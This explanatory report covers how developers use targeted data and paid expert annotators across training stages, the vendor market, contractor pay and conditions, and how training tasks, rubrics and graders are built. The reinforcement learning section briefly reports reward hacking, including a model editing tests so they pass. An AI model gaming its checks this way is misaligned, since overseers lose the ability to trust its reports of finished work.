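# How targeted data and paid human annotation shape what AI models can do

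## At which stages of training do developers add data chosen for a purpose?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its continuations match the examples they supply. Most of those examples are still text gathered in bulk, much of it from the internet. Developers now also add a good deal of *targeted data*, which is made or collected to improve a chosen ability, such as repairing software or filling in a spreadsheet. Some of it comes from *annotators*, people (usually contractors) whom developers pay to write, label, compare or score examples, and models generate much of the rest. A *data vendor* is a company that recruits annotators and sells their work or the software environments in which models practise.

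Developers add targeted data at every stage of training, but a single example looks quite different from one stage to the next. The first stage, *pretraining*, is by far the largest. Many developers now follow it with *midtraining*. The last stage, *post-training*, shapes the model's behaviour and skills through supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

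To see the differences, suppose a hotel's booking program charges guests for one night too few whenever a stay runs past the end of a month, and someone has to find and fix the bug.

### Pretraining

In pretraining, a model is given stretches of text and learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage. The largest of the six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, was trained on 15.1 trillion.

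Pretraining data might include the booking program, with or without the mistake, as one source file among millions. The model learns the grammar of programming languages and the usual ways of handling dates from such files, but it gets very few examples of anyone working on a fault. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip maker NVIDIA, points out that pretraining text usually presents code one file at a time and contains almost no records of *agents*, which are models that act through tools such as a command line.

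People wrote most web text for purposes other than training models, but developers still decide how much of each kind of text to include, and they increasingly generate some themselves. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that models wrote them. The K2 team also compared three data recipes. In trial models of 1.5 billion parameters, a recipe rich in instruction-style examples averaged 40.5 on 13 benchmarks (standard tests), against 36.6 for a recipe rich in web text. When the team extrapolated to a model of about 31 billion parameters, the web-heavy recipe came out ahead, 57.4 to 55.1, and the team chose it. This reversal is a forecast, since the target was some twenty times larger than any model used to fit the curves. If the forecast is right, it gives one reason developers still use bulk text, which is that examples made for a purpose help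 small models but stop adding much as models grow, while broad text continues to help.

### Midtraining

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and proposes one: a phase shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, on more specialised text with some general text mixed in. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that the term first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose as strengthening specified capabilities, such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, while keeping the general ones intact. Olmo 3's developers, for instance, chose 100 billion tokens of midtraining data to raise scores in code, mathematics and question answering.

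The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on different text. For the booking fault, a good source is the *pull request*, which a programmer uses to submit a change to a shared project, often with an explanation, a linked bug report and reviewers' comments. Singhal and colleagues collected 12.1 million pull requests from public projects. Each example gives the project's details, the date, the list of files and the relevant code, followed by the programmer's change. The model learns to predict the repair from the state of the project before it.

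A pull request records what a programmer changed but little of the reasoning behind it. The K2 team had a language model write plausible reasoning before each edit, which produced 14.6 million documents that combine real code with invented reasoning. The team also turned pull requests into tasks and recorded a model working on them, which added 2.3 million sessions.

Singhal and colleagues tested the effect of midtraining by comparing a base model with a copy midtrained on 500 billion tokens. After identical fine-tuning, the midtrained copy solved 64.5 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and the other solved 60.7 percent. On a version covering more programming languages, the scores were 62.8 and 55.8 percent. They also used a shorter run of 100 billion tokens to compare the effects of different kinds of data. Pull requests, whole repositories and other natural material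 raised the Verified score after full fine-tuning only from 59.7 to 60.5 percent. When recordings of agents at work made up a tenth of the mix, the score reached 63.5 percent, so most of the gain on this test came from the small part of the data that most resembled the task.

The effect can be very specific. In one test from the same study, a model must work out the final state of a file from its history of edits. Without edit histories in the training mix, a model got 1.3 percent of the files exactly right after 10 billion tokens, compared with 29.8 percent when edit histories made up half of the mix. But these scores did not reliably predict how well models fixed bugs after post-training, so a developer can achieve a large gain on a narrow exercise without knowing how much it will help in practical work. The bug-fixing results also call for some caution, because each comparison is a single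 run and the researchers warn that differences of one or two points may be chance. On a larger model, midtraining raised the score on a harder test of long programming tasks from 11.7 to 15.7 percent, while two of the three SWE-bench scores ended slightly lower than without it.

### Supervised fine-tuning

A supervised fine-tuning example pairs a request with a good response, which the model learns to imitate. In the hotel example, the request is the complaint about the missing night. The response may be the corrected code, or a whole working session in which a worker opens the file, runs the tests, edits a line and runs the tests again. Developers usually train the model on the worker's steps and leave out the computer's replies. When Singhal and colleagues included the replies during midtraining, the model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 37.8 to 27.5 percent.

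At this stage the model mostly learns how to behave, such as what a helpful answer looks like, when to run a test, and how to recover from an error. People used to write these responses, but in published recipes models now write most of them. The K2 team recorded sessions from stronger "teacher" models. For the hardest tasks, it gave a second model the reference solution and the hidden tests so that it could add hints to the solver's reasoning. Rerunning failed tasks in this way raised the share of tasks with at least one successful session from 54 to 73 percent. For most of training, the team kept sessions that ended in a wrong answer, because it thinks that exploring a project and planning a change are worth imitating either way. It replayed the correct sessions at the end. Many developers would probably disagree that failed sessions are worth imitating on tasks where a wrong answer looks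 much like a right one.

### Preference training

Here an example consists of a request, two or more responses, and a judgment of which is better. The method suits qualities that people can recognise more easily than they can write down. For example, two repairs to the booking program might both produce the right bill for the guest who complained, but one corrects how the program counts nights, while the other adds a special rule for stays that begin on the 31st. An experienced programmer would prefer the first, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like it.

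In the classic version, often called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers first train a separate *reward model* to predict the verdicts. The reward model gives each response y to a request x a score r(x, y). For each pair, with y₁ the preferred response and y₂ the other, training minimises −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. This quantity shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Olmo 3 used a shortcut, direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

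Preference judgments can come from sources other than people. Two of the smaller K2-Horizon models tended to get stuck repeating themselves, so the team built preference pairs from the models' own repetitive output and used them to train the models to repeat themselves less.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

At this stage the example has a task, a *training environment* and a *grader*, but no response to copy. The environment is the software setting in which the model attempts the task, and the grader is the test, program or model that scores the attempt. For the hotel, the environment would be a copy of the booking code from before the repair, with the tools to run and edit it. The grader would run tests that fail on the faulty code and pass on a correct repair. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this trade for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, and their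 first example is a bug fix of this kind.

The model attempts the task several times, the grader scores each attempt, and training reinforces whatever the successful attempts did. If the *pass rate*, the share of attempts that succeed, is 0 or 100 percent, the model learns nothing, because no attempt did better than another. Since nobody demonstrates a solution, the model can find methods that no annotator wrote down. It can also learn *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the intended work. For example, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), published in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests so that they would pass.

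For the many tasks that have no automatic test, developers use a *rubric*, a list of criteria usually written by an expert. Another model scores the attempt against these criteria. Criteria for the booking repair might include whether the change addresses the cause of the fault and whether it leaves other bills alone.

The stages do not always run in the usual order. The largest K2-Horizon model had its last round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning in five fields (search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while knowing when to abstain). Developers also reuse successful attempts from reinforcement learning as midtraining text, according to Barber and Denain. A single source can provide data for several stages. The K2 team's collection of pull requests supplied midtraining documents and recorded sessions, as well as about 38,000 environments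 for reinforcement learning.

### From general helpfulness to specified skills

Much of this practice goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which started from GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters that could write fluently but often failed to do what a user asked. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. The contractors wrote example answers for a fine-tuning set of about 13,000 prompts. For another set of 33,000 prompts, they ranked the models' answers, four to nine at a time; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used a further 31,000 prompts, without human labels, for reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on those rankings.

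The researchers called the result InstructGPT. Annotators preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. At equal size, they chose InstructGPT over GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time. Annotators who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of the annotators who trained it. These comparisons measured usefulness on prompts from people who mostly wanted ideas or something written. They do not show that the small model had more knowledge than GPT-3, and the training initially lowered scores on some academic tests.

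OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the method as one that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. Bringing out an existing ability, as opposed to teaching a new one, is called *elicitation*. OpenAI argued that the added training could teach only so much because it used under 2 percent of the compute and data of pretraining. That argument is weaker now, because training after pretraining is no longer always so small. The largest K2-Horizon model had about 1.9 trillion tokens of midtraining, roughly an eighth of its pretraining volume.

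Volume alone does not show that a model has learned something new. Testing it several times on each task gives somewhat better evidence, because training that only makes a model more dependable should raise its success rate on a single try without much changing the share of tasks it can solve in several. In Singhal and colleagues' 500-billion-token run, that share also rose, by 2.3 to 4.7 points across four benchmarks, which they take as a sign that midtraining extends what the model can solve. This evidence is weak because most of those figures are based on three attempts per task, and the model without midtraining might have solved the same tasks if given ten.

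Developers have also changed what they ask of people. For InstructGPT, OpenAI screened contractors partly for their skill at spotting harmful answers, and asked them to judge overall quality. Patel and AJ reported that by mid-2025, AI companies were recruiting people with doctorates in science and engineering to write questions hard enough to challenge a model, and rubrics for marking the answers. OpenAI had gathered more than 260 physicians to write rubrics for a test of health questions, and Patel and AJ add that developers can also train a model on whatever they can measure this way. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that tasks had spread from mathematics and code to office work, such as filing an expense report or updating customer records. One interviewee, the founder of a company that builds environments, said that writing a good task takes knowledge of the field more than skill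 in machine learning.

A developer can therefore specify a skill narrowly and have experts or models produce the training tasks for it, but the training may also affect other skills. *Transfer* is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. Developers have reason to want it, and one founder complained to Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but do not transfer as well as others. Training can also teach a model habits that developers did not intend. The K2 team chose every programming task in its set and took great care to vary them, but in every recorded session the project sat in a folder named "workspace". The model went on looking for that folder in tests where the project was somewhere else. On tasks that did not give the location, it needed twice as many commands and its pass rate fell by 40 percent.

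## Who produces the data, and what does it cost?

Developers buy much of their targeted data from vendors and many of their training environments from small start-ups. They also employ their own experts, and some developers work with software companies to build environments around those companies' products.

### Data vendors

Vendors used to sell much simpler work. Around 2020, people in Venezuela and other low-wage countries labelled cars and streets in photographs through platforms such as Remotasks, owned by the vendor Scale AI. Julián Posada, a researcher at Yale University, interviewed workers on these platforms over six years. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) describes one of them, a former computer teacher who earned just over $2 on his first day. Posada writes that companies that once sent labelling to these countries now recruit doctors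 and lawyers.

According to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), Scale AI had revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024, and all the large developers bought from it. In June 2025 Meta acquired 49 percent of the company in a deal that valued it at about $29 billion, and some of Scale's staff moved to Meta's AI group. Several of Meta's rivals then mostly stopped giving Scale work because they did not want Meta to see which data they were asking for. Scale kept some data contracts and still runs Outlier, a platform for expert work.

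Most of the vendors that filled the gap started out in recruitment. Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies, using an AI interviewer. Mercor changed its business because so many AI developers asked it for professionals who could write training data, according to Josh Dzieza's report for The Verge and New York Magazine, which 凤凰网 ran in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, began connecting its users with this kind of work in 2025. Surge is a larger and more established vendor, and in January 2026 Kourabi and Patel put its revenue at close to $1 billion a year. They think it also sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports valuations of $25 billion for Surge and $2.2 billion for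 Turing, another vendor.

These companies mainly offer people at short notice. One founder told Barber and Denain that "they have the guys", meaning that a vendor can staff a large project faster than a developer could hire for it.

Mercor's sales show how fast demand has grown. Brendan Foody, its co-founder and co-chief executive, put them at an annual rate of over $2 billion in June 2026. By November he claimed $3 billion, with $250 million in the latest month and more than 100 customers, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. These figures include the 60 to 70 percent of billings that goes to contractors, so The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation* estimated Mercor's own share in July at $600 million to $800 million a year.

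In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation, although some of the money went to employees who sold shares. Riley (2026) notes in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that most of its work so far has been for the leading AI developers. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) expects ordinary companies to become buyers too, as they train open models further on their own work. Foody has a product to sell, but there is also a business reason to look for new customers, since data start-ups seem to have no lasting advantage over one another, as Stephanie Palazzolo argued in The Information. Contracts run from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, so a newcomer can quickly reach $10 million in annualised revenue and presumably lose it to a competitor just as quickly.

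### Environment builders, in-house teams and software companies

Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 start-ups that sell training environments. Almost all have fewer than 20 employees and work for one to three customers. Some hire programmers overseas to copy the screens of a food-delivery site, so a model can practise ordering a meal without placing real orders. OpenAI bought hundreds of such copies to train ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates websites. Other start-ups copy workplace software such as Slack (messaging) or Salesforce (customer records), and Mechanize builds software engineering tasks. The distinction between these firms and the data vendors is disappearing, since Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing now sell environments as well. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

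Anthropic has often been the first customer of a new environment company, and Kourabi and Patel believe it works with more than a dozen. They suspect it wants many suppliers to compete so that prices fall. They think OpenAI buys from fewer vendors but spends more on data overall. OpenAI is also building its own team to produce human data, while xAI has recruited "AI tutors" directly since it began. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently moved substantially more of this work in-house. A developer that does the work itself avoids paying the vendor's margin and keeps its training priorities confidential, and its own staff may be the best experts available for tasks in AI research.

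Software companies have a different advantage, their knowledge of how their products behave in unusual cases. Anthropic has partnered with Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories, and OpenAI with the online commerce companies Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain think such partners probably help create environments or tasks, but the terms are not public. Google hardly needs partners for office work, because it owns Docs, Sheets and Slides and can see how people use them. Kourabi and Patel think internal politics, more than technical difficulty, has kept Google from training its models on that usage data.

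### What contractors earn

The most widely repeated figure, that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, comes from the company. Lora Kelley reported it in a New York Times article, which The Star in Malaysia republished as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In October 2025 the daily total was over $1.5 million, according to Briefly's *Mercor pays over $1.5 million a day to humans training AI*. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*, from spring 2026, cites Bloomberg for a figure of more than $2 million.

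The $4 million figure is plausible given Mercor's sales. At $2 billion in annual sales, a 60 to 70 percent share for contractors is $3.3 million to $3.8 million a day, and sales were still rising that summer. If contractors received the same share of November's $250 million, they earned a combined total of more than $5 million a day.

The number of contractors is harder to interpret because it stayed at about 30,000 while daily pay more than doubled. Either the average contractor was earning far more or the count was out of date. If both figures are right, $4 million a day comes to about $930 a week per contractor, which is only nine or ten hours of work at Mercor's average hourly rate. Foody also writes of more than five million experts in Mercor's network "getting paid" to train models. Even $5 million a day, split among five million people, would be a dollar a day each, so most of them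 must have had little or no paid work.

Mercor's website gives an average rate of $90 an hour, and a Financial Times profile gave $95, according to Ben's Bites' *A profile of Mercor, which pays ~$2M per day to ~30K experts*. Al Bayan reported in September 2026 that Mercor had put the average at about $105. Individual rates vary far more. The table gives advertised and reported rates; those for attorneys and physicists come from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

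| Work | Pay per hour | Vendor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners in venture capital firms | up to $1,000 | Surge | Al Bayan |
| Management consultants, investment bankers | $300 to $500 | Surge | Al Bayan |
| Civil rights attorneys | $400 | not named | PYMNTS |
| Radiologists | up to $375 | Mercor | Ben's Bites |
| Psychiatrists | up to $350 | Mercor | Al Bayan |
| Physicians in the United States | up to $180 | Outlier (Scale AI) | Infobae |
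| Physicists | $170 | not named | PYMNTS |
| General tasks, such as reviewing search results | about $50 | Mercor | Al Bayan |
| Swahili language work in Tanzania | up to $12.50 | Outlier (Scale AI) | Infobae |
| Tagalog language work in the Philippines | up to $7.50 | Outlier (Scale AI) | Infobae |

Most of these figures are the maximum pay listed in advertisements meant to attract applicants. The American advertisement is for a physician and the Philippine one is for someone who knows Tagalog, though Cook, in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, describes the jobs as the same work. The pay gap between the countries therefore combines the effect of a medical degree with the effect of living in a poorer country.

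### What developers pay

Developers do not publish what they pay for tasks and environments, so the most useful figures come from Barber and Denain's study, published early in 2026. They interviewed 18 people, nine on calls and nine in writing, who worked at environment start-ups, leading developers, and younger AI companies known as "neolabs". Four more people checked the findings without adding to them. The study quotes interviewees by role, not by name, and the founders among them have an interest in what buyers consider a normal price. Its figures are a rough guide to the market in late 2025.

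Several interviewees agreed that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A very complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Environments cost extra. Barber and Denain cite SemiAnalysis's figure of about $20,000 for a copy of a simple website, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a good copy of a product as complicated as Slack. A copied application can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 500 tasks, the simple copy would add $40 to the cost of each and the complicated one $600.

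Prices also depend on who else may use the material. Two founders said independently that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. A seller would therefore have to sell a shared environment to four or five buyers to earn what one exclusive customer pays, but most of these start-ups have no more than three customers.

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute in 2026, about $19 billion, of which $1 billion is roughly a twentieth. The comparison is loose because it sets one company's possible spending against another's projected spending, and environments are only part of what developers spend on data. But even Mercor's gross sales to all its customers, at $3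 billion a year, are less than a sixth of OpenAI's projected compute spending.

The balance is different for a single order of tasks. At $200 to $2,000 each, 10,000 tasks would cost a developer between $2 million and $20 million to write. Mechanize estimates that training a model on a task uses about $2,400 of compute, or $24 million for the whole set. Even at the top of the usual price range, writing the tasks costs less than training on them. An order of this size is realistic. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks, although it extracted them from public projects rather than paying experts to write them.

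This makes poor tasks expensive. If a fifth of the $200 tasks were useless, perhaps because the grader was wrong, the developer would spend $3,250 for each task that worked. For the same money, it could have paid $850 a task for a set with no failures. Avoiding failures would not by itself justify paying $2,000 a task unless more than about 41 percent of the $200 tasks were useless.

The real calculation is less simple because a developer can test tasks and discard bad ones before spending the full amount of compute, which favours cheap tasks. On the other hand, a faulty grader can teach a model to cheat, which is worse than wasting compute. The $2,400 figure is also an estimate by Mechanize, which sells tasks and so gains if buyers conclude that quality is worth paying for. Still, if a developer's compute costs are anywhere near that level, I expect it is sensible to pay several times the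 lowest price for tasks that are reliably better.

### The contractor's position

Money alone may not buy that reliability. Barber and Denain's interviewees found it harder to manage experts and check their work than to find them, and one wondered how to make sure that contractors were not simply using language models. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers and found some reasons why contractors might use them.

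One of them, whom he calls Katya, had lost her work in content marketing to AI. Mercor hired her on condition that she install monitoring software, and added her to a project where several hundred people were writing questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and detailed scoring criteria. Her managers called the customer "the client" and did not explain what the project was for. She liked the work and the pay. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She later joined a nearly identical project where she also had to find questions the model got wrong. She had the same time for each task and earned $8 an hour less.

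Secrecy of this kind is normal in the industry. Projects have code names, and contracts forbid workers who discover the client's identity from telling anyone, including colleagues. A former tutor spent his days marking, to the millisecond, when people in short recordings started and stopped speaking. Nobody told him why, but he guessed that he was helping a chatbot converse more naturally. Developers want to hide their plans from competitors, but a contractor who does not know how a model will be used is less likely to notice that a task is badly designed.

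Almost everyone Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose while time limits and pay fell. A retail expert had eight hours for each task at first, then five, then three and a half. She began to switch off the monitoring software and ask chatbots for help. Vendors strictly forbid using chatbots because they are selling human expertise. Another worker turned off the timer and finished his tasks unpaid because he feared managers would remove him for being slow. The developer still gets human work this way, but the recorded hours understate how long it took. The vendors say they need the monitoring software to record hours accurately and catch people who use AI.

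Pay can also fall from one project to the next. In late 2025, according to AI Productivity, Mercor abruptly ended a Meta project called Musen, which employed about 5,000 people at $21 an hour, and offered work on a new one at $16. Mercor justified the lower rate by promising steadier work. One designer who had labelled videos for Meta told Dzieza that the new project was the same job under another name.

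Other reporting describes similar instability. In Longreads (2026), the screenwriter Ruth Fowler recounts being hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it gives "as much notice as possible when these projects change". Bianet interviewed a communications expert whose project tripled its workforce. Her paid hours then fell from 20 a week to three in her last two weeks, and she spent much of the remaining time refreshing her screen, unpaid, in case a task appeared. Reporters are more likely to hear from people with a grievance, so these accounts cannot show how common such experiences are. They are consistent with the payroll figures, which imply that the average Mercor contractor has far less than a full week's work.

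Some projects may end because they have succeeded. According to Al Bayan, a speech and language consultant who worked with Mercor said the model learned from her corrections so quickly that within weeks it relied less on her expertise. A vendor can then move on to another field, which a specialist usually cannot do.

Contractors have little protection when work stops. Outlier's terms allow Scale AI to withhold payment during an investigation and to close an account immediately for any reason. Posada found the same wording in Remotasks's 2021 terms, so the doctors who now work for Outlier have accepted conditions written for people labelling photographs. Workers in San Francisco sued Scale AI over unpaid wages and expenses. The company and its co-defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million, of which up to about $4.2 million would go to lawyers, but denied breaking the law. The court gave preliminary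 approval and scheduled the final hearing for 30 October 2026, but the judge had not ruled by 17 November, according to Infobae.

A separate Texas lawsuit, White v. Mercor, alleges that the company wrongly treats its experts as independent contractors even though it sets their rates, controls their hours and watches their screens. If courts rule that these workers are employees, vendors would have to pay for more of the waiting time and overtime that contractors now absorb, and would probably pass some of that expense on to developers through higher task prices.

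## How is a weakness in a model turned into training tasks?

Someone first has to find work that the model does badly. Benchmarks show some of it, and vendors pay people to look for more. Workers in Josh Dzieza's report, as published by 凤凰网, write "stumpers", requests meant to make a model fail. One of them, the retail expert whose time limits kept shrinking, was trying to stump a model with requests about dashboards for managing stock. She found this much harder than it sounds, partly because models fail in unexpected places. A model may solve an advanced physics problem and then tell a traveller to change between two rail lines that don't connect.

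To write useful training tasks, annotators need to know what kind of mistake a model made, not just that its answer was wrong. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Surge, gives an example from CoreCraft, a simulated company where models handle customer support. A search for the brand "Vortex Labs" found nothing because the database stored the name without a space. Less adaptable models accepted the empty result, while others tried a different search. To correct this, a developer could order tasks in which the first search fails for many reasons. If the reason were always a missing space, the model might learn to handle only that case.

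Sometimes a model fails because of faults in its environment. Before a training run, Mercor examined failed attempts and found that the PowerPoint tool returned nothing even when it had worked, the PDF reader scrambled tables with several columns, and some standard software was missing (*Training frontier knowledge work agents*, 2026). Repairing these faults and making a few related changes raised an open model's average score from 22.74 to 28.69 percent without any training. If Mercor had trained first, the model would have practised working around broken tools.

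### Writing the task

For professional work, a vendor often builds a simulated workplace before anyone writes a task. Foody described a legal example in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. Lawyers from large firms write a scenario based on a project they worked on, and outline the emails, messages and documents that the real team would have had. Models help write these files, and Mercor loads them into copies of office applications. In one task, the model has to find the relevant facts in the files and compare the maximum liability of an oil tanker company with that of an energy company under a particular act.

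The workers in Dzieza's account describe the same process. Teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers get their own email accounts and calendars and act out a business project, producing a hundred or more files. One project was about a mining company considering whether to start building data centres. A different team then uses the files to write requests that the model fails at, along with rubrics and ideal answers. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a public benchmark of this type, has 480 tasks in 33 simulated workplaces, about 15 for each. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the tasks.

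Besides professional knowledge, Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted task writers to know how professionals use their software and to have spent a lot of time with current models. One thought that a heavy user of a coding assistant might have a better idea than an AI researcher of what the best models can almost do.

At Surge, according to Mehta and colleagues, an expert writes the prompt and a reference response, and then the grading criteria. A second expert reviews the work, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements. Before writing the criteria, the first expert reads several models' responses and restates what the user wants and why. Suppose a user asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. Criteria based only on the words of the request would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary, and training would make the model produce such lists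 more often.

The task also needs a definite answer. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a banker who could base a valuation on either the mean or the median of some figures. If nothing in the files indicates which to use, a grader that accepts only the median will mark a reasonable choice wrong. Mercor's experts revised such tasks by putting the firm's preference in an email or a spreadsheet, where the model has to look for it, as a new employee would.

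### Three kinds of grader

For code, the grader is usually a set of automatic tests. In the earlier hotel example, one test would check that a stay from 30 January to 2 February comes to three nights. Others would check that the repair doesn't change bills for stays within a single month. These tests are easy to run thousands of times, but they only catch errors that somebody thought to test for. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests even though some are much better engineered than others.

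For mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with a stored correct answer. Nobody has to build an environment, but the program doesn't check the working, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a sound argument.

Law, finance and medicine rarely allow either method, so developers use a rubric, which a second model, known as the *judge*, applies to the response. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a study from Scale AI, define the reward as

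R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the response satisfies it and 0 if not. They point out that a test or an exact answer is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

One of their rubrics concerns how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause complications.

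The table uses two invented answers. The cautious answer recommends 150 mEq and explains the risk but shows no arithmetic. The full-dose answer correctly calculates 780 mEq, calls the acidosis severe, and recommends giving the whole amount at once. The table scores the full-dose answer twice, once with a strict judge and once with a lenient judge that counts a two-part criterion as met when the answer satisfies only one part. The original rubric gives the last item a weight of −1. The table instead awards a point for avoiding the mistake, which is how Gunjal and colleagues word such items for training.

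| Criterion | Weight | Cautious answer | Full dose, strict judge | Full dose, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
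| Says the acidosis is severe and calls for caution | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Does not omit the risk of rapid correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **23** | **13** | **8** | **13** |
| **Score** | | **0.57** | **0.35** | **0.57** |

With the lenient judge, an answer that recommends five times the reference dose scores as well as the cautious one. The scores also depend on the weights. In training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced these weights with 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. The cautious answer then scores 0.62, and the full-dose answer scores 0.51 even with the lenient judge, mainly because leaving out the warning now loses almost as many points as missing an essential criterion.

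### Checking the task

Before a task is used to train a model, a second annotator should solve it "blind", using only the prompt and the files. If this person reaches the same answer as the author, the task is possible and the instructions are sufficient. The check matters most for tasks the model never solves, because its failures could mean that the task is either hard or broken. One founder told Barber and Denain that a pass rate of zero is acceptable only if a blind solve has succeeded.

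The judge also needs checking. At Surge, the task's author grades a reference response by hand and compares that grade with the judge's verdict. The author then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and confirms that the judge's verdict changes too. In an example from Mehta and colleagues, one criterion was that a poem should avoid alliteration. The judge marked "his heart" as a violation, so the author had to define alliteration as repeated initial consonants on stressed syllables.

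A rubric that works for the reference response can still fail on an approach its author didn't anticipate. Foody told Sequoia Capital that Mercor therefore has the customer's model attempt each task ten times, scores the attempts, and uses both people and other models to check the scores. He also said that some leading developers buy 50,000 tasks a month, which would mean 500,000 attempts to check. If an expert spent six minutes on each, this would take 50,000 hours a month. Mercor could supply those hours, since Foody says its total was 2.5 million in the second quarter. But each reviewer has to know the field about as well as the rubric's author, and someone has to check the reviewers.

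This fits what Barber and Denain heard. One founder said that maintaining quality while producing more tasks was the "number one bottleneck", and another said it was the only thing limiting his revenue. A researcher complained that many copied websites are too buggy to be useful for training.

Some flawed tasks would pass all of these checks. The retail expert, for example, asked two chatbots how to change her request so that they could not answer it. She then asked a third whether the result sounded like AI writing and had it make the text sound more human. A task produced this way may be solvable and have an accurate rubric, but it reflects what a chatbot predicted would be difficult rather than a problem that retailers have.

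### Choosing the difficulty

A task also has to suit the model that will train on it. The reason lies in how *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a widely used training method, compares a group of attempts at the same task. The signal from an attempt with reward r is

A = (r − m) / s

where m is the mean reward of the group and s is its standard deviation. A positive signal makes the steps in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

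If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success a score of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. A single success among eight would score +2.65. If none or all of the attempts succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the attempts provide no training signal.

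Hard tasks therefore need many attempts. If a model passes a task 2 percent of the time, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 15 percent for eight attempts, 73 percent for 64 and 92 percent for 128. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Foody prefers somewhat easier tasks, which the model fails on its first try but solves once or twice in 16 attempts.

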